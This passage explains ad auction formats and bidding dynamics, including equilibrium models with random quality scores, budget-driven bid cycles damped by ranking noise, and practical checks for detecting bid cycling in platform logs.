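Display advertising, the banners and videos on other companies' websites, moved in the opposite direction, from second-price to first-price auctions. PPC Land's *First price* attributes this to header bidding, in which a website offers one ad space to several exchanges at once and compares the prices they submit. If an exchange's top two bids are $8 and $5 per thousand views, under second-price rules it submits $5.01 and loses to an exchange that submits $6. Under first-price rules it submits $8 and wins. Several exchanges began testing first-price auctions in 2017, and Google switched its Ad Manager system to them in 2019, but not Search or YouTube.

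Bidders have much less reason to cycle here, because each auction sells a single view, so a losing bidder has no lower slot to fall back on, and Google's *Simplifying programmatic* promised that no buyer would see another's bid before the auction. But buyers now have to estimate how far below their value to bid, and most leave this to software. PPC Land cites a 2018 test on 15 sites in which prices were 59 percent higher under first-price rules, presumably because many buyers had not yet adjusted. Bichler and colleagues note that some exchanges later reported large revenue losses from the switch. In October 2025 Index Exchange, one of the early adopters, said that first-price rules had widened the gap between the highest and lowest bids for identical views, which is a sign of volatile bidding but not necessarily of a cycle.

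Search ads still use second-price payment in 2026. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* explains that an advertiser pays the minimum needed to clear a threshold and beat the ad below. Google combines the bid, the ad's quality and other factors into a number called Ad Rank. In Google's example, five ads have ranks of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and an ad needs 40 to appear above the search results and 8 to appear below them. The first ad pays just enough to beat 50, the second to clear 40, the third to beat 10 and the fourth to clear 8. The fifth doesn't appear.

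According to the same page, two ads with similar ranks have a similar chance of winning a position, and the higher-ranked ad becomes more likely to win as the gap grows. OpenAI's newer market follows the search model. *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" with maximum bids, and recommends starting at $3 to $5 per click.

### When quality scores vary from search to search

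Outbidding a rival by a cent wins the top slot only if the rest of the ranking formula stays the same. In practice the platform estimates a new click probability for every search, since one ad may appeal more to women in New York and another to men in San Francisco. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz model this with two advertisers who each value a click at $1. For each search, each ad gets a score q, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, that measures its chance of a click in the top slot relative to the highest possible chance. The lower slot brings α times as many clicks. The platform ranks ads by bid times score and charges each advertiser its own bid. Advertisers bid without knowing the scores.

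Suppose advertiser 1 bids b₁, which is no more than its rival's b₂. If its own score is q, it gets the top slot when the rival's score is below (b₁/b₂)q, which happens with probability (b₁/b₂)q. Averaging over q, its payoff per search is

(1 − b₁) × [ α/2 + (1 − α)b₁/(3b₂) ].

The first term in the square brackets is the clicks it would get from the lower slot alone, and the second is the extra clicks from sometimes getting the top one. Now let both bid b and consider a slightly higher bid. It gains (1 − b)(1 − α)/(3b) from extra clicks and loses α/2 + (1 − α)/3 by paying more for all of them. The two are equal when

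b = 2(1 − α)/(4 − α).

A different formula applies when b₁ is above b₂, but it has the same slope where the bids are equal. The payoff curve bends downwards on both sides, so no other bid does better and this is an equilibrium.

At α = 0.7, the equilibrium bid is about 18 cents. Bidding one cent more raises an advertiser's chance of the top slot from 50 percent to about 53 percent, whereas on Overture an extra cent raised it from 0 to 100 percent. Dropping the bid to zero, the move that restarted Overture's cycle, would earn 35 cents on the model's scale, compared with 36.8 cents for staying at the equilibrium bid.

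Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz don't study how bidders would find this point, but in a simple check, the two bidders reach it by taking turns choosing their best response. Starting from a bid of 1 cent, they bid about 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 15 cents and level off at 18. Their bids climb as they would in a saw-tooth cycle but don't drop afterward. A learner would have to find the same point from noisy results, which is harder.

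At α = 0.7, first-price payment brings in about 0.164 per search, compared with 0.1 under GSP. Both auctions give the top slot to the ad with the higher score, so the difference comes entirely out of the advertisers' profits. Under GSP each advertiser bids 30 cents, the value of the extra clicks in the top slot, and the ad in the lower slot pays nothing because nobody is below it. Under first-price payment the lower ad pays 18 cents a click. Having only two bidders and no minimum price therefore favors first-price payment. In a similar calculation with three equal bidders, revenue is about 0.46 against 0.41, and the advantage falls from more than 60 percent to about 14 percent.

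With n equal bidders for the two slots, the equilibrium bid is

(n − 2α)/(n²/(n − 1) − α),

which at α = 0.7 is 42 cents with three bidders and 65 cents with five. Unequal values don't destroy the equilibrium either. If the weaker bidder's value rises, both bid more. If the stronger bidder's value rises, it bids more and the weaker one bids less, because the top slot has become harder to win. When the second bidder values a click at 50 cents instead of $1, the bids are about 10 and 7 cents, and first-price payment still earns more than GSP, by about 0.079 to 0.063. That ranking can reverse when the lower slot is nearly worthless or nearly as good as the top one.

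### How much variation it takes

The equilibrium needs a lot of randomness. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz vary it by drawing scores uniformly between u and u + 1, so that a larger u makes the ratio between two scores more predictable. The equilibrium exists only if

α ≤ (9u² + 12u + 4)/(36u³ + 45u² + 21u + 4).

| Highest score relative to lowest | Largest α with an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| No limit (u = 0) | Any α below 1 |
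| 7 times | 0.70 |
| 3 times | 0.40 |
| 2 times | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times | 0.12 |
| 1.1 times | 0.03 |

As scores become more predictable, a small bid increase wins the top slot more often, so the two advertisers push each other's bids up. Eventually each would rather bid zero and take the lower slot for free, and the saw-tooth cycle returns.

Since 0.7 is a fairly typical value for a second slot, an ad's chance of a click would have to vary about sevenfold between searches for the same keyword. That seems a lot for search, where the query already reveals most of what the user wants. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz expect scores to vary more in display advertising, and point out that this matches where Google uses each payment rule. Other sources of randomness, such as rivals that drop out when their budgets run low, would also help.

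### A little noise for bidders with budgets

Budget-limited bidders can cycle even with only one slot for sale, but much less noise is enough to stop the cycling. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics of bid optimization in online advertisement auctions*, study advertisers who multiply all their values by one number to set their bids. Each advertiser lowers that number by a small step ε if its budget ran out before the end of the day, and otherwise raises it by ε, up to a maximum of 1.

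In one example, two advertisers each have a daily budget of $500, and both value each of the day's 1,000 ad views at $1. Both bid about 50 cents, one slightly more. The higher bidder wins nearly every view, runs out of money late in the day and lowers its bid. The other then raises its bid and wins most of the views, and the two keep switching places daily. The seller collects about $500 a day for views worth $1,000.

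The remedy is to multiply each bid by a random factor, drawn separately for every search, before ranking the bids. In the simulations, the factor lies between about 0.9 and 1. Advertisers with nearly equal bids then share the views, so neither runs out of budget early. Both raise their bids to about $1, and the seller's revenue doubles.

Borgs and colleagues prove that this works in first-price auctions with any number of bidders and keywords, provided the steps are small enough. After some time, nobody runs out of money until close to the end of the day, and every advertiser either spends nearly its whole budget or bids nearly its full value. The steps have to be small relative to the noise because the noise limits how many views change hands. If one bidder moves up a step of size ε and its rival moves down one, at most a share 2ε/δ of the views switches, where δ is the width of the noise.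 With ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.1, at most a fifth of the views switch, whereas without noise all of them can.

The proof does not cover second-price auctions, but in simulations of 150 random markets, each with ten bidders, five keywords and three slots, bids settled much more often with noise under both payment rules. Noise also raised revenue and efficiency in 79 to 97 percent of the markets, though only by 1.5 to 5 percent on average.

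Noise of about 10 percent is enough here because these bidders pay more whenever they have money left and never try to get the same slot for less. The last row of the table shows that this much noise would hardly affect profit-seeking advertisers on a page with two slots. How much noise a platform needs therefore depends on why the bids are moving.

### Who controls what

| Setting | Controlled by | Evidence that it steadies bids | Cost |
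|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price payment | Platform | Theory of fixed equilibria; mixed field evidence | Jamming; return-on-spend bidders can oscillate |
| Ranking noise | Platform | Proof for first-price bidders with budgets, simulations for second-price | The better ad sometimes loses; prices are harder to check |
| Limits on bid changes | Platform | Slows a cycle, but no evidence that it ends one | Favors whoever can move fastest |
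| Showing the winning bid | Platform | Simulated Q-learners | May help rivals retaliate |
| Small steps | Agent's owner | Proof with ranking noise; large steps can cause chaos | Slow adjustment |
| Randomized bids | Agent's owner | Same proof, if every bidder does it | Some overpaying and some lost ads |

In 2006, according to Edelman and colleagues, Yahoo capped how often bidding software could change a bid, while people could still change theirs by hand without limit. A cap that slows everyone equally lengthens the saw-tooth cycle without removing its cause. If some bidders can move faster than others, the cycle can stop, but the seller earns less. Suppose the $10 advertiser in the earlier example has fast software under first-price payment, and the $4 and $2 advertisers adjust once a day. The $4 advertiser can't hold the top slot for more than a moment, so it settles at $2.01, and the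 $10 advertiser pays $2.02 for the top slot. The seller gets about $605 an hour. If the $10 and $4 advertisers could both move quickly and looked one move ahead, bids would cycle between about $2 and $3, and the seller would average about $750 an hour.

Bids that change in small steps take longer to adjust. In the simulations by Borgs and colleagues, bids start at 20 cents and rise 1 percent a day, so they take about 160 days to reach $1. Software that raised bids 1 percent every 15 minutes would need less than two days, but it would see far fewer auctions between updates.

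An agent's owner can also add the noise. The proof by Borgs and colleagues still holds if winners pay the randomly reduced bid instead of the original one, so either the platform or the bidding software can draw the random factor. However, it is hard to get every advertiser to randomize, and doing so is unattractive to those who profit from the cycle, such as the best-responding bidders in the earlier two-slot example.

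Platforms increasingly set advertisers' bids as well as the auction rules. In ChatGPT's ad system, OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* sets and adjusts bids within the advertiser's budget, and it is the default for eligible new groups of ads. Such a platform could coordinate step sizes and noise across bidders, which no single advertiser can do, but advertisers then have to trust it not to use the same controls to raise prices. Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency* reports a federal court's finding that Google used internal "pricing knobs" to raise search ad prices by 5 to 15 percent at a time, which advertisers couldn't distinguish from normal fluctuations. The court ordered Google to disclose auction changes that could raise costs. Search Engine Land's *What is RGSP?* describes a similar dispute over random ranking, in which the Justice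 Department argued that Google's randomized version of GSP makes the auction unfair, while Google says that it gives users better results.

### Finding a cycle in the bid logs

A platform or a company that runs many agents can test for cycling with ordinary logs that record the time of every bid change, the payment rule, the resulting rank and the price per click. Under second-price rules, the price per click matters most, because a bidder's maximum bid can swing widely while the price stays the same.

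1. **Count changes and measure the daily range for each bidder.** In Yuan's data for June 15 to 25, 2002, bidders averaged 21 changes a day and a range of 62 cents. One bidder changed its bid 4,934 times in a day, so medians are safer than averages. Frequent changes are a reason to look further, but they don't establish a cycle.
2. **Compare rises with falls.** A saw-tooth has many small rises and a few large falls, as on the Overture keyword that Zhang and Feng studied.
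3. **Find out where the falls happen.** Work out how often a bid falls from each level. If bidders are best-responding, falls should bunch near the price at which the lower slot becomes the better deal. Resets on a timer would happen at any height.
4. **Check whether bidders are reacting to each other.** Count how many rises land exactly one step above a rival's current bid, and how soon after the rival's last move.
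5. **Measure how steadily one ad outranks another.** Yuan uses the share of each day that advertiser A spends above advertiser B. A share that stays near one half means that they keep trading places. If the ranks flip while the bids stand still, the cause is ranking noise or changing quality scores.
6. **Compare neighboring days.** In one of the simulated markets without noise, efficiency was much lower on odd-numbered days than on even-numbered ones, and a weekly average would have hidden it. For bidders with budgets, Borgs and colleagues count a market as settled if nobody runs out of money before the last tenth of the day and everyone either spends 90 percent of its budget or bids at least 90 percent of its value.
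7. **Compare the spread of bids over successive periods, each longer than the last.** If the spread stays the same, the long-run frequencies have probably settled even if the bids haven't. Periods of equal length could miss a cycle that slows down as the learners accumulate history.

These checks can show that bids move together, but a common cause such as a daily rhythm in demand could produce some of the same patterns. To test whether the agents are driving each other's bids, an analyst can hold one agent's bid fixed for a few randomly chosen periods, each longer than the suspected cycle, and watch the others. If the other bids settle during those periods and start moving again afterward, the agents are driving each other. If they carry on as before, the cause lies elsewhere, possibly among the remaining agents, and the next test is to fix a different agent's bid.
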